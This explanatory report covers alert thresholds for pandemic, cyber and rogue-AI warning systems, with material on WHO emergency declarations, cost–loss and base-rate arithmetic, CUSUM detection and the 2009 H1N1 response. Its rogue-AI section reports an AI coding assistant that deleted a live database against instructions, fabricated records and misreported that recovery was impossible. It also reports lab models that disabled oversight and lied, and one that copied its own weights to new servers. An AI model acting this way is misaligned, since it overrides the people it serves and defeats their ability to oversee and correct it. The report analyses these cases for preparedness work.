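# Setting alert thresholds against false alarms in pandemic, cyber and rogue AI warning systems

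## Warning systems, emergency declarations and rogue AI activity

In a warning system, some people watch for a danger and tell others about it in time for them to act. Weather services run such systems for storms, health agencies for disease outbreaks, and security agencies for attacks on computer networks. More recently, researchers have proposed them for AI agents, programs built on AI models that carry out tasks with little human direction, in case some begin to act outside anyone's control. Whoever runs a warning system has to set an alert threshold, which is the amount or kind of evidence that is enough to raise the alarm.

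If an alert threshold is set too low, it produces false alarms, and people who receive many of them may stop paying attention. A threshold set too high leads to missed alarms, where the alert for a real threat comes too late to help or not at all. Critics accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of raising undue alarm over H1N1 influenza in 2009 and of acting too slowly on Ebola in 2014. The same Director-General, Margaret Chan, made both decisions under the same treaty and the same definition of an emergency, which suggests that the wording of a threshold only partly determines when an alert is issued.

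The 2009 complaint about H1N1 concerned overstated severity rather than a false alarm in the strict sense, because the virus was real and did spread. An alert overstates severity when the threat is real but proves mild.

### Signals, alerts, declarations and responses

People use the word "warning" loosely for four different things. A signal is an observation, such as a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases in one hospital or heavy traffic from a computer that should be idle. An alert is a message to those who must prepare. A declaration is a formal act with legal or political effect, made by a person or body with the authority to make it. The response is what people then do, such as isolating patients, disconnecting machines or spending money.

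These usually come in that order, but none of them guarantees the next. A health ministry can fail to act on a signal for weeks. A hospital can prepare after an informal alert, long before a minister declares an emergency, and hardly anyone may respond once the minister does. Closing a border is also far more disruptive than sending a message to hospitals, so it would be odd to demand as much evidence for the message. Critics who say an agency "cried wolf" often wrongly blame its declaration for the disruption caused by a response that other people chose.

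Intelligence analysts also distinguish indicators from indications. An indicator is a development they have decided in advance to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it is occurring. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, adopts this practice, known as indications and warning, from the Cold War, when American analysts used it to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. In cyber defence, analysts derive indicators partly from a given attacker's capabilities and use them to decide what information to collect. A documented incident or intelligence finding that matches an indicator is an indication, and one or more indications can trigger a specific response. Listing indicators beforehand is useful largely because, without a list, analysts can easily explain away an awkward signal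 or read too much into a harmless one.

### How WHO declares a health emergency

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are binding treaty rules for how states and WHO report and respond to health threats that cross borders. States rewrote them in 2005, after the 2003 SARS outbreak, and the new version came into force in 2007. According to WHO's overview, *International Health Regulations*, they bind 196 countries and require WHO to maintain a global early warning function. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, last amended them through its 2024 resolution *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments*. The amended text has been current since 19 September 2025 and applies to 182 of the 196 countries.

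The process that can lead to a declaration usually starts when a country's officials assess an unusual event with the standard decision instrument annexed to the treaty. If the event may amount to an international emergency, they must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. WHO can also start from other reports, but it must ask the state concerned to verify them. The state then has 24 hours to give an initial reply and whatever information it has.

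WHO then alerts other governments in confidence, giving them the information they need to respond to the risk. It may not make what a state has notified generally available to them until one of several conditions is met. These include the Director-General determining that the event is an emergency, WHO confirming international spread, and evidence that control measures are unlikely to succeed. One legal effect of a declaration is therefore to free WHO to share what a state has told it.

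The formal emergency is called a public health emergency of international concern, or PHEIC, and its definition has three parts.

- The event must be extraordinary. The treaty defines an "event" as a manifestation of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease, but offers no definition of "extraordinary".
- It must constitute a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease. A "risk" here is a likelihood, so the disease need not have crossed a border yet.
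- It must potentially require a coordinated international response. Again the test is what may become necessary.

The definition of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) sets no minimum number of cases or deaths and no minimum severity. The WHO Director-General can therefore declare one early, on the prospect of spread alone, and a fairly mild disease can qualify if it is new and travels widely. Two competent people can cite the definition correctly and still disagree about whether the same outbreak is a PHEIC.

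The Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency. Under the text that the World Health Assembly adopted, he or she must consider the information from the affected state, the decision instrument, the scientific evidence, the advice of an Emergency Committee, and an assessment of the risk to health, the risk of international spread and the risk of interference with international traffic. There is no formula for combining these factors. The Director-General must also consult the affected state, but if the two cannot agree within 48 hours on whether there is an emergency, the matter still goes to the Emergency Committee procedure, so the state can argue against a declaration but cannot veto it.

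The Emergency Committee is a group of outside experts whom the Director-General selects from a standing roster for each event. Its members should include at least one expert nominated by an affected state. The committee gives its views on whether the event is a PHEIC, when a PHEIC should end, and what WHO should advise countries to do. The affected state may present its case to the committee but may not ask it to postpone the meeting. The Director-General makes the final determination and sends all states the decision, the committee's views and the names of its members. The Director-General can go against the committee's advice, but all states would see the disagreement.

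After declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, which may cover travellers, goods and transport. Under the treaty these are non-binding advice, and they lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. Governments decide whether to close borders or vaccinate people, and they may do more or less than WHO advises. The first PHEIC under the revised rules was declared for influenza in 2009. In WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), Harvey Fineberg, who chaired the committee that reviewed the handling of the outbreak, called it the rules' first major stress test. A PHEIC was then a single yes-or-no step, but the 2024 amendments added a higher level, the pandemic emergency.

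### Alert levels and the severity of incidents

Cyber security agencies more often use graded alerts, which have several levels. A cyber alert level is a published rating of the current general danger to computer networks in a country or sector, usually on a short scale of colours or numbers. Network operators use it to decide how much precaution to take. A raised level does not imply that anyone has broken into a particular network.

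Unlike an alert level, a severity score rates an incident that has already happened, by the damage done or the difficulty of repair. A roadside sign that rates today's forest fire danger as "high" shows a level, while the number of hectares a fire has burned measures its severity. Danger can be extreme on a day with no fires, and a careless camper can still start a destructive fire in a damp week.

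Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale from 0 to 5 for the overall risk that humans lose control of AI systems. At Level 1, worrying behaviour has appeared only in research or controlled evaluations. At Level 2, there are isolated incidents in systems that people actually use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. At Level 3, multiple incidents show a consistent pattern across different uses. At Level 5, control mechanisms have failed at a fundamental level and corrective measures no longer work. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) instead sorts single incidents into three classes of severity and matches each to a class of response. For an AI system that works against its operators, the Class 0 response is closer monitoring and targeted isolation, and the Class 1 response is shutting down networks and denying the system computing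 power. The Class 2 response is shutting down critical infrastructure, including electricity, and accepting catastrophic collateral damage in order to survive, so a false alarm at this level would itself cause a catastrophe.

An incident can score low on severity and still matter a good deal for the general alert level. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, created more than 4,000 fake user records, and wrongly told its users that they could not restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the event as isolated and quickly contained, but they find deception, self-preservation and scheming, three of their seven indicators, in behaviour of this kind. The deletion and the fake records are not in doubt, but this reading of the assistant's motives is, since a system can produce false statements without planning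 to avoid correction. The damage was confined to one company, but someone setting a general alert level would ask how many other assistants with the same access would do the same.

### The range of rogue AI activity

Rogue AI activity means actions by AI agents that their operators did not authorise. These actions vary so widely that an alert suited to some would make little sense for others.

Mild cases of rogue AI activity include an agent exceeding its authority in a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes laboratory experiments in which some models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Nobody was harmed, and the instruction partly encouraged this behaviour. Such experiments show that a model can behave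 this way, but they are poor evidence of how often it will do so in ordinary use.

Further along the range, an agent reaches outside systems. It gets into networks or tools that its operator never gave it, acquires higher permissions, or moves data to somewhere it can use later. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list this among their indicators as unauthorised resource acquisition, and note that it leaves traces such as unexpected network connections and unusual permission requests. It also puts third parties at risk, since the owner of the outside system has not agreed to the risk and may not know that an AI agent is involved. An agent can do all this during a test if the test environment has a hole in it, so knowing that an event began as a test is little help in placing it on the range.

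The most extreme case is an agent whose copies persist and multiply without an operator. The agent would have to copy its code and its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) onto new machines, obtain computing power to run them, and survive attempts to shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes at least one laboratory study in which a model, when it had the chance, copied to new servers code and weights that the researchers had presented to it as its own. The report also found that current models could not reliably complete other key steps, such as passing the identity checks of companies that rent out computing power. That finding is now dated, because the report appeared in February 2026, before the AI incidents of that summer, and illustrates the point with results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, models from 2024 and early 2025.

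Only the most extreme cases in this range come close to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls loss of control. Under its definition, at least one general-purpose AI system is operating outside anyone's control, and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. Both conditions must hold, so an agent that has broken into another company's servers, but that its operator can still switch off at little cost, has gone rogue without any loss of control. The report separates such scenarios from present cases of AI behaving in unintended ways, and says that they would require capable systems, a propensity to use those capabilities against human control, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop the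 necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

Other definitions are looser. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the United States in September 2025 is broader still. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise it, a system that behaves contrary to human instruction can already be in a loss-of-control scenario. The assistant that deleted the database would arguably qualify under the bill, but it falls far short of the international report's definition. Gruetzemacher, who adopts the report's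 narrow definition, acknowledges that the field has not agreed on one. This makes false alarms hard to count, because the same alert can be correct under one definition and false under another.

The narrow definition can't serve as the alert threshold either. By the time an event meets it, regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so the alert would almost always come too late. A threshold at the mild end would trigger an alert every time a model broke a rule in a laboratory. A workable threshold has to lie between the two, but Somani and colleagues found in July 2025 that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. It is also largely unsettled who would declare the emergency. The sequence that Gruetzemacher draws from earlier work runs from detection and verification to response and recovery, with no separate step for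 a declaration, although he accepts that the harsher measures would need authorisation at the national security level.

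## How the costs of error, base rates and delay set a threshold

Doctors, weather forecasters and engineers all have to set thresholds, and they share a fairly simple theory for doing so. It can be used to work out what someone who picks a threshold is assuming about the harm each kind of error does, how rare the threat is and how much harm comes from waiting, but not to tell whether a particular outbreak or attack is real.

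### Four outcomes and the trade-off between errors

A threat is either present or absent, and a warning system either gives an alert or does not, so there are four possible outcomes: a hit (an alert for a real threat), a false alarm, a missed alarm (a real threat but no alert), and a correct silence (no threat and no alert).

Errors occur because evidence is ambiguous. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, use the example of glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure inside the eye. In their simplified version, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes have pressures from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 and above will miss some diseased eyes and misdiagnose some healthy ones. If the doctor lowers the threshold to 20, they will catch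 more diseased eyes but give more healthy patients a false alarm.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off for a given detector. Each point is one possible threshold. Its height is the detection rate, the share of real threats that trigger an alert, and its distance from the left is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that trigger one. The curve climbs from the bottom left, where nothing triggers an alert, to the top right, where everything does. The two middle rows below use figures that Swets and colleagues made up to illustrate breast cancer screening.

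| When to give an alert | Cancers detected, of 100 | Cancers missed, of 100 | False alarms, of 100 healthy women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Probability of cancer above 5% | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Probability of cancer above 2% | 95 | 5 | 50 |
| Always | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Lowering the threshold from 5% to 2% detects 15 more of every 100 cancers, but it also gives false alarms to 30 more of every 100 healthy women. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how bad each kind of error is and how many healthy women there are for each woman with cancer.

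Only better evidence reduces both errors at once. In a study that Swets and colleagues describe, general radiologists read a set of mammograms unaided, then read them again months later with a checklist of visual features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. At a false alarm rate of 20%, their detection rate rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have used the improvement to cut false alarms from 20% to 8% while finding as many cancers as before. Critics who accuse an agency of both too many false alarms and too many missed threats may therefore be right on both counts, but moving the threshold will fix only one.

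### The cost–loss rule

How much evidence is enough depends on what people will do once they have the alert. Suppose that a precaution costs C whether or not the threat turns out to be real, and that a real threat causes a loss of L if nobody takes the precaution. Assume for now that the precaution prevents the whole loss. Anyone who acts pays C for certain. Anyone who does not act pays L with probability p, which comes to pL on average. Acting is cheaper when C is less than pL, and dividing both sides by L gives the cost–loss rule:

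act when p > C/L

Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the rule to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Running up the hill costs six villagers an hour's work each at $10 an hour, or $60 in total, while a wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the probability of a wolf is above 0.1. If the probability is only just above 0.1 for most of his cries, nearly nine in ten of them will be false, but the villagers will still be no worse off on average for answering every one. A large share of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that a threshold is too low.

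The same threat can justify some actions at a much lower probability than others. If L = 1,000, in any unit of cost, a notice to hospitals or network operators that costs 5 is worth sending once p is above 0.005. Extra staff cost 100, so their threshold is 0.1, and a shutdown costs 500, so its threshold is 0.5. At a probability of 0.2, only the notice and the extra staff are worth their cost.

An agency cannot set a good threshold for a single alert that triggers all three responses. If it chooses 0.005, it will shut things down on very little evidence, and if it chooses 0.5, it will send the notice far too late. This is the basic argument for graded alerts. Swets and colleagues make the same point about diagnosis, where a decision maker with several graded actions available can set two or three thresholds on one scale of probability.

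People who receive the same alert also differ in their costs. In a forecast verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, each user picks a threshold to match their own cost–loss ratio. A hospital with spare beds can prepare cheaply and should do so early, while a full one has to cancel operations to make room and should wait for more evidence. An official who announces only "alert" or "no alert" in effect chooses one ratio for everybody, but publishing the probability as well lets each recipient choose their own threshold.

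The example wrongly assumes that a notice costing 5 prevents the whole loss. If it did, there would be no reason to order a shutdown costing 500. Low-cost actions usually prevent only part of the loss. If an action prevents a fraction e of the loss, it saves peL on average, and the rule becomes p > C/(eL). A notice that prevents a tenth of the loss has a threshold of 5/100, or 0.05, ten times higher than before. An action that costs more than the loss it prevents is not worth taking even if the threat is certain.

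When the actions differ in effect, each has to be compared with the next weaker action as well as with doing nothing. Moving up to the stronger action is worthwhile only if p exceeds the extra cost divided by the extra loss prevented. The table applies this to the same threat, assuming that the agency picks one of the three actions and that the notice prevents a loss of 100, the extra staff 500 and the shutdown all 1,000.

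| Action | Cost | Loss prevented | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the next cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Extra staff | 100 | 500 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Shutdown | 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The shutdown costs 400 more than the extra staff and prevents 500 more of the loss, so it is the best choice only when the probability is above 0.8. At a probability of 0.6, it would be better than doing nothing, but extra staff would be better than either. Officials who defend a drastic measure by comparing it with doing nothing should often be comparing it with a milder measure instead.

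### Base rates and the meaning of an alarm

The cost–loss rule needs the probability that a threat is present, which an alarm does not directly supply. That probability depends on the base rate, which is how often the threat is present among all the cases the system examines. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) starts with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. In a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

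Axelsson then imagines a small office network that logs a million records of activity a day, including ten records from each of two intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records, which would be extremely good performance, it would still raise about ten false alarms a day. Its predictive value, the share of alerts that are real, would be 20 out of 30, or about 67%.

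If the detector catches only 70% of the intrusion records, there are 14 real alarms and ten false ones, and the predictive value falls only to 58%. A higher false alarm rate lowers it much more. If one harmless record in 1,000 triggers an alarm, there are about 1,000 false alarms a day, and the predictive value is 2% even if the detector catches all 20 intrusion records. When threats are this rare, designers gain more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few intrusions.

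The term "false alarm rate" causes confusion because it has two meanings. Axelsson uses it for the share of harmless records that trigger an alarm, while Roulston and Smith use it for the share of warnings that prove false. In the office network with perfect detection, the first rate is 0.001% and the second is 33%, so a vendor and a security officer could correctly quote very different false alarm rates for the same system.

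Axelsson calls his base rates subjective, so they should not be read as measurements. In the published test results he reviewed, several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his target, while a few came close to it. Those results are more than 25 years old, but the arithmetic still applies. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, still found enough false positives to argue that researchers should study them as closely as successful detections.

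Predictive value can serve as the probability in the cost–loss rule. If L = 1,000 and each action prevents the whole loss, an alarm that is right 2% of the time justifies a notice costing 5 but not extra staff costing 100, while one that is right 67% of the time justifies even the shutdown.

The calculation also works in the other direction, to show how strong the evidence has to be. Swets and colleagues give a formula for this that uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the threat is present than if it is absent. For a base rate b and an action that prevents the whole loss, their formula comes down to:

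act when the likelihood ratio > (1 − b)/b × C/(L − C)

The first factor is the odds against the threat before anyone looks at the evidence. In the second factor, C/(L − C), C is the extra cost of a false alarm over a correct silence, and L − C is the extra cost of a missed alarm over a hit. For the extra staff, this factor is 100/900, or one ninth. If the threat is present in one case in ten, the break-even likelihood ratio is 1, so evidence that favours neither side would leave the decision balanced. If it is present in one case in 100, the evidence must be 11 times as probable with the threat as without it to reach break-even, and at one in 1,000, 111 times. A threshold that works well in a specialist clinic, where many patients are ill, will therefore produce far too many false alarms in a general population.

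A second check can make a weak alarm more useful. In the case where 1,020 records a day trigger alarms and only 20 are real, suppose an analyst applies a different test that confirms 90% of real intrusions and wrongly confirms 5% of harmless records. That leaves 18 real alarms and 50 false ones, so the predictive value rises from 2% to 26%. The second test works well because the first alarm has already raised the base rate among the records the analyst examines. It helps much less if both tests make the same mistakes, for example because the same unusual but innocent software triggers both.

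But a second check takes time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal from a detector is expensive because so many are false, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. Whether to wait depends on what the threat does in the meantime.

### Detecting a rise over time

Many threats first appear as an increase in small events, such as pneumonia cases, failed logins or unauthorised actions by AI agents, none of which would justify an alert alone. The simplest approach is to issue an alert when one week's count exceeds a fixed limit. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) points out that this ignores the information in earlier weeks. Four slightly bad weeks in a row may be more worrying than one very bad week, but a limit on single weeks could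 miss them.

The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running score S. Each week the new score is:

S = max(0, S + x − μ − k)

Here x is the week's count, μ is the usual count, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The system issues an alert when the score S exceeds the threshold h. Counts above μ + k raise S and lower counts reduce it, but S can't fall below zero. Without that limit, a long quiet spell could make S so negative that a later rise in counts wouldn't trigger an alert.

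Suppose the usual count is 2, k is 1, h is 5, and the counts over five weeks are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Each week the score changes by the count minus 3 (the usual count plus k), but it cannot fall below zero. It stays at zero for the first two weeks, then rises to 1, 3 and 6. The alert comes in week five, when the score first exceeds h. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best k is half the increase one wants to detect, so a k of 1 is best for detecting a rise from 2 events a week to 4.

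With h at 2 instead of 5, the alert would have come a week earlier. But a single unusual week with 6 events would also have triggered an alert, since that alone raises the score to 3. With h at 5, the score would drift back to zero over the next three ordinary weeks without triggering an alert.

The usual measures of this trade-off are the average time between false alarms and the detection delay, which is the time from the start of a change to the alert for it. *XCHART Statement* (SAS Institute, 1999) tabulates both for CUSUM. The figures below are for k = 0.5 and a sudden rise of one unit. A unit here is one standard deviation, a measure of how much the data normally vary, so the figures are not directly comparable with the raw counts above.

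| Threshold h | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 |

Each step in h adds two weeks of delay and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. Raising h from 3 to 6 adds six weeks of delay and reduces false alarms from about one every two years to about one every 49 years. *Ultimate limits for quickest quantum change-point detection* (2022) gives the general pattern, in which the time between false alarms grows exponentially with h while the delay grows only in proportion to it. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) describes the same trade-off for detectors of cyber attacks, where a defender can shorten the delay only by accepting more false positives.

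A better formula would not remove this trade-off between false alarms and delay. Xie and colleagues report proofs that, for any given limit on the rate of false alarms, no procedure has a shorter worst-case average delay than a slightly modified CUSUM. The delay is shorter when the change stands out more from the noise in the data. In their example, the average of the data shifts by only a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th observation. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 takes 60 more observations to detect the shift, or two months if the data arrive daily. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker, but it would have given a false alarm at the 112th observation.

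These results hold for independent observations whose normal pattern is known. Real events often come in clusters, as when one sick traveller infects a whole ward, and clusters make false alarms more common than the table shows. The CUSUM score also climbs when reporting increases but the underlying events do not, for example when a health ministry starts testing twice as many people or a company installs better logging.

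### What delay costs when a threat grows

Two extra weeks of delay may be acceptable in exchange for fewer false alarms if the problem is steady, but a growing threat gets larger during the delay. If a threat doubles every d days, a delay of t days multiplies its size by 2^(t/d). The six weeks between the lowest and highest thresholds in the table would make a threat about 2.6 times larger if it doubles monthly and 64 times larger if it doubles weekly.

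The second figure overstates the problem somewhat, because a fast-growing threat is also easier to detect. In the earlier example of an office with 2 events in a normal week, a new threat might add 1 event in the first week, then 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 in the following weeks. With k still at 1, the CUSUM score goes 0, 1, 4, 11, 26, 57. The alert comes in week four if h is 10, week five if h is 20, and week six if h is 40. So doubling h delays the alert by about one doubling time, and the threat is about twice as large when the alert comes.

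Delays after detection, such as days spent verifying a report, convening a committee or getting a signature, do not get shorter as the threat grows. If a threat doubles every three days, it becomes eight times larger during nine days of procedure, however good the detector was.

Growth also changes how sure one should be before acting. Suppose that an action costs 100 and would stop a threat that, if real, has so far done damage of 100. Two more weeks of investigation would settle whether it is real. Waiting saves the 100 if the threat turns out to be absent, but if it is real the damage keeps growing in the meantime. With A for the damage so far, acting now is better when:

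p × A × (2^(14/d) − 1) > (1 − p) × C

If the threat doubles every 28 days, acting at once is worthwhile only when p is above 0.71. With the same evidence, the threshold falls to 0.5 for a doubling time of 14 days, 0.25 for 7 days and about 0.06 for three and a half days. The calculation assumes that the investigation will be conclusive and that the action will work just as well and cost no more in two weeks. The second assumption is optimistic for anything that spreads, and the thresholds would be lower without it.

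### Unknown probabilities and permanent alarms

The rule is hard to apply to the threats that matter most, because nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, or how to put a price on it. Swets and colleagues note that someone who cannot estimate costs and benefits separately can estimate just their ratio, which removes part of the difficulty. An official may have no idea what a pandemic would cost and still be confident that preventing it is worth more than 200 times the price of a notice to hospitals. Any threshold implies such a ratio, and officials should know which ratio theirs implies. Those who refuse to shut a system down until they are 50% sure are treating the loss as only twice the cost of the shutdown.

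Rough ranges can also be enough to decide on low-cost actions. Suppose the loss is between 1,000 and 100,000, its probability is between 0.01 and 0.2, and either of two actions would prevent the whole loss. A notice costing 5 is worth sending at every point in those ranges. For a shutdown costing 500, the probability threshold could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.5, so the ranges don't determine whether to shut down. The objection is therefore strongest for drastic measures, where a mistake also does the most harm.

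However, setting a threshold requires probabilities as well as a ratio of costs. Estimating a detection rate requires past cases in which the truth eventually came out, and there are none for an unprecedented catastrophe. The alternative is to fix the false alarm rate that people will accept, say 10%, and take whatever detection rate results. Engineers usually set h in CUSUM this way too. This method needs only records from ordinary times, which are plentiful, but it leaves unknown how many real threats the system would miss. Choosing an acceptable false alarm rate is still a judgement about costs, even if nobody states them.

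The opposite worry is that the rule would keep the alarm on permanently. If the possible loss is 10 million, the rule justifies a shutdown costing 500 at any probability above one in 20,000, and some threat will always seem at least that likely to somebody.

One reply is that a permanent shutdown costs 500 every week, or 26,000 a year, so its weekly cost should be compared with the loss that each further week would prevent. Sometimes that loss will be larger. People should then budget for the shutdown as a standing precaution, like fire doors, and keep the alarm for times when the danger rises above its usual level. CUSUM measures danger relative to that level by subtracting μ. But the usual level may itself be too dangerous, and a system that reports only increases will never give an alert about it.

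The harm done by drastic action also tends to rise with the size of the threat. Cutting off electricity to stop an AI system, the most extreme response in Gruetzemacher's scheme, would itself be a catastrophe, so C is also enormous and the threshold need not be low.

Roulston and Smith argue that the threshold should also be kept high because people stop responding to warnings that are mostly false. In their model, compliance falls as the threshold falls, and reaches zero when the warning is always on. In the simplest version, forecasts of every probability are equally common and the share of people who comply equals the threshold. The best threshold is then about 58%, even for a precaution that costs almost nothing. This is close to the 60% probability at which the UK's Met Office issued early warnings of severe weather at the time.

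This is weaker support for high thresholds than it appears, because Roulston and Smith assumed the link between false alarms and compliance rather than measuring it. They also found that for rare events and very intolerant users, raising the threshold above C/L cut average costs by less than 5%, because such users respond only to near-certain warnings, which are very rare. For a rare catastrophe, it is better to have the low threshold trigger actions that do not depend on the public's patience, such as closer monitoring by a few specialists. Even then, a threshold of one in 20,000 is hard to apply, since no analyst can reliably tell a probability of one in 10,000 from one in 100,000.

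## The charge of overreaction to H1N1 in 2009

In the spring of 2009, WHO had to decide how strongly to warn the world about a new influenza virus before anyone could measure how dangerous it was. It declared an international emergency in April and a pandemic in June. Most people who caught the virus recovered without medical care, and within a year European parliamentarians were accusing WHO of frightening governments into wasting large sums of public money.

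### From a Mexican village to phase 6

By 6 April 2009, a flu-like illness had affected 444 of the roughly 2,600 people in La Gloria, a pig-farming community in the Mexican state of Veracruz. WHO's regional office for the Americas saw local press reports and asked Mexico about them on 12 April. Mexican officials replied that the event might be an international emergency. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States found that a virus from Mexican patients was genetically identical to one from two sick children in California. In its report for WHO, Fineberg's committee gives the dates of later events.

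| Date | WHO's decision | Known spread |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2009 | Declares a PHEIC, keeps the pandemic alert at phase 3 | Outbreaks in Mexico and the United States |
| 27 April 2009 | Moves to phase 4 | New cases in Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom |
| 29 April 2009 | Moves to phase 5 | 148 confirmed cases in nine countries |
| 11 June 2009 | Moves to phase 6, a pandemic | 26,563 confirmed cases in 73 countries by 9 June |
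| 10 August 2010 | Ends phase 6 and the PHEIC | Confirmed cases in more than 214 countries and territories |

WHO raised the alert twice within five days, then waited 43 days before raising it to the final phase. When deciding on phase 5, Margaret Chan consulted only the chair, vice-chair and rapporteur of the Emergency Committee, a shortcut that Fineberg's committee later criticised.

### A scale that measured spread

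The phases were separate from the PHEIC. WHO had introduced them in 1999 so that governments could raise their preparedness step by step, and it posted a revised version on 25 April 2009, the day it declared the PHEIC.

| Phase | Condition | Main action that WHO advised |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Ranges from no known human infection with a circulating animal flu virus to small clusters of human cases | Write and rehearse national plans |
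| 4 | The virus passes between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community | Try to contain it at the source; elsewhere, get ready |
| 5 | Sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries of one WHO region | Affected countries carry out their pandemic plans; others prepare for imminent spread |
| 6 | The same, plus at least one country in another WHO region | The same as in phase 5 |

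The criteria in the table do not include how ill people become. A virus that caused only mild illness could reach phase 6 if it spread far enough. A far deadlier virus that passed poorly between people would stay at phase 3, as would be the case with the H5N1 avian influenza that WHO had spent years preparing for.

The scale also had six phases but only three sets of actions. Fineberg's committee called this structure needlessly complex and suggested three phases, and WHO later replaced the scale. Phase 4 existed mainly to trigger an attempt at containment, for which planners thought they would have at most three weeks. When WHO declared phase 4, Keiji Fukuda, who led the response, told reporters that the virus had already spread too widely to contain. The move from phase 5 to phase 6 called for no new kind of action from affected countries, but it was the only step labelled "pandemic".

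Two days before the declaration, Fukuda said that phase 6 would mean the virus was spreading more widely, not that more people were becoming seriously ill. But reaching the highest number on a scale can lead people to expect the worst. Peter Doshi, in *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza*, contrasts the phases with hurricane categories, which rise with the strength of the storm. Chan later told Fineberg's committee that the phases were meant to raise preparedness without alarming the public but had done the opposite.

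### How mild the pandemic was

Paul Flynn, a British Labour politician, led an inquiry for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from the national parliaments of 47 countries. A motion titled "Faked pandemics" prompted the inquiry. Flynn's *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010) described excessive responses to an influenza of moderate severity, but did not allege that the pandemic was faked. PharmTech's *WHO May Have Overrated H1N1 Pandemic* quotes him as calling it "a pandemic that never really was". The resolution that followed, the Assembly's *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), declared that WHO had "vastly overestimated" the pandemic's seriousness at the outset.

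Flynn's best evidence is the gap between predicted and recorded deaths. The British health department had given planners a figure of about 65,000 deaths as a worst case, not as a forecast, and the country had recorded 360 by January 2010. Worldwide, laboratories had confirmed 17,919 deaths by late April 2010 and about 18,500 by the time the pandemic ended.

But the confirmed count is far too low. It includes a death only if a laboratory found the virus in a sample from the patient, which seldom happens where clinics are few. In 2012 a team led by Fatimah Dawood of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated how many people had died in the first twelve months. They multiplied the share of people who fell ill in 12 countries by the share of ill people who died in five rich countries, then adjusted the result upwards for countries where respiratory infections kill more often.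 This gave about 201,000 respiratory deaths and 83,000 from heart disease and strokes brought on by the infection. The total of about 284,000 was 15 times the confirmed count, with a range from about 152,000 to 575,000. The range is wide because the method places half the deaths in Africa and South-East Asia, where the data were poorest.

In 2013, Lone Simonsen and colleagues instead counted deaths above the usual level in the weekly records of about 20 countries with a third of the world's population, and projected the result to the rest. They estimated 123,000 to 203,000 respiratory deaths for the last nine months of 2009. Two independent methods therefore give a toll in the low hundreds of thousands.

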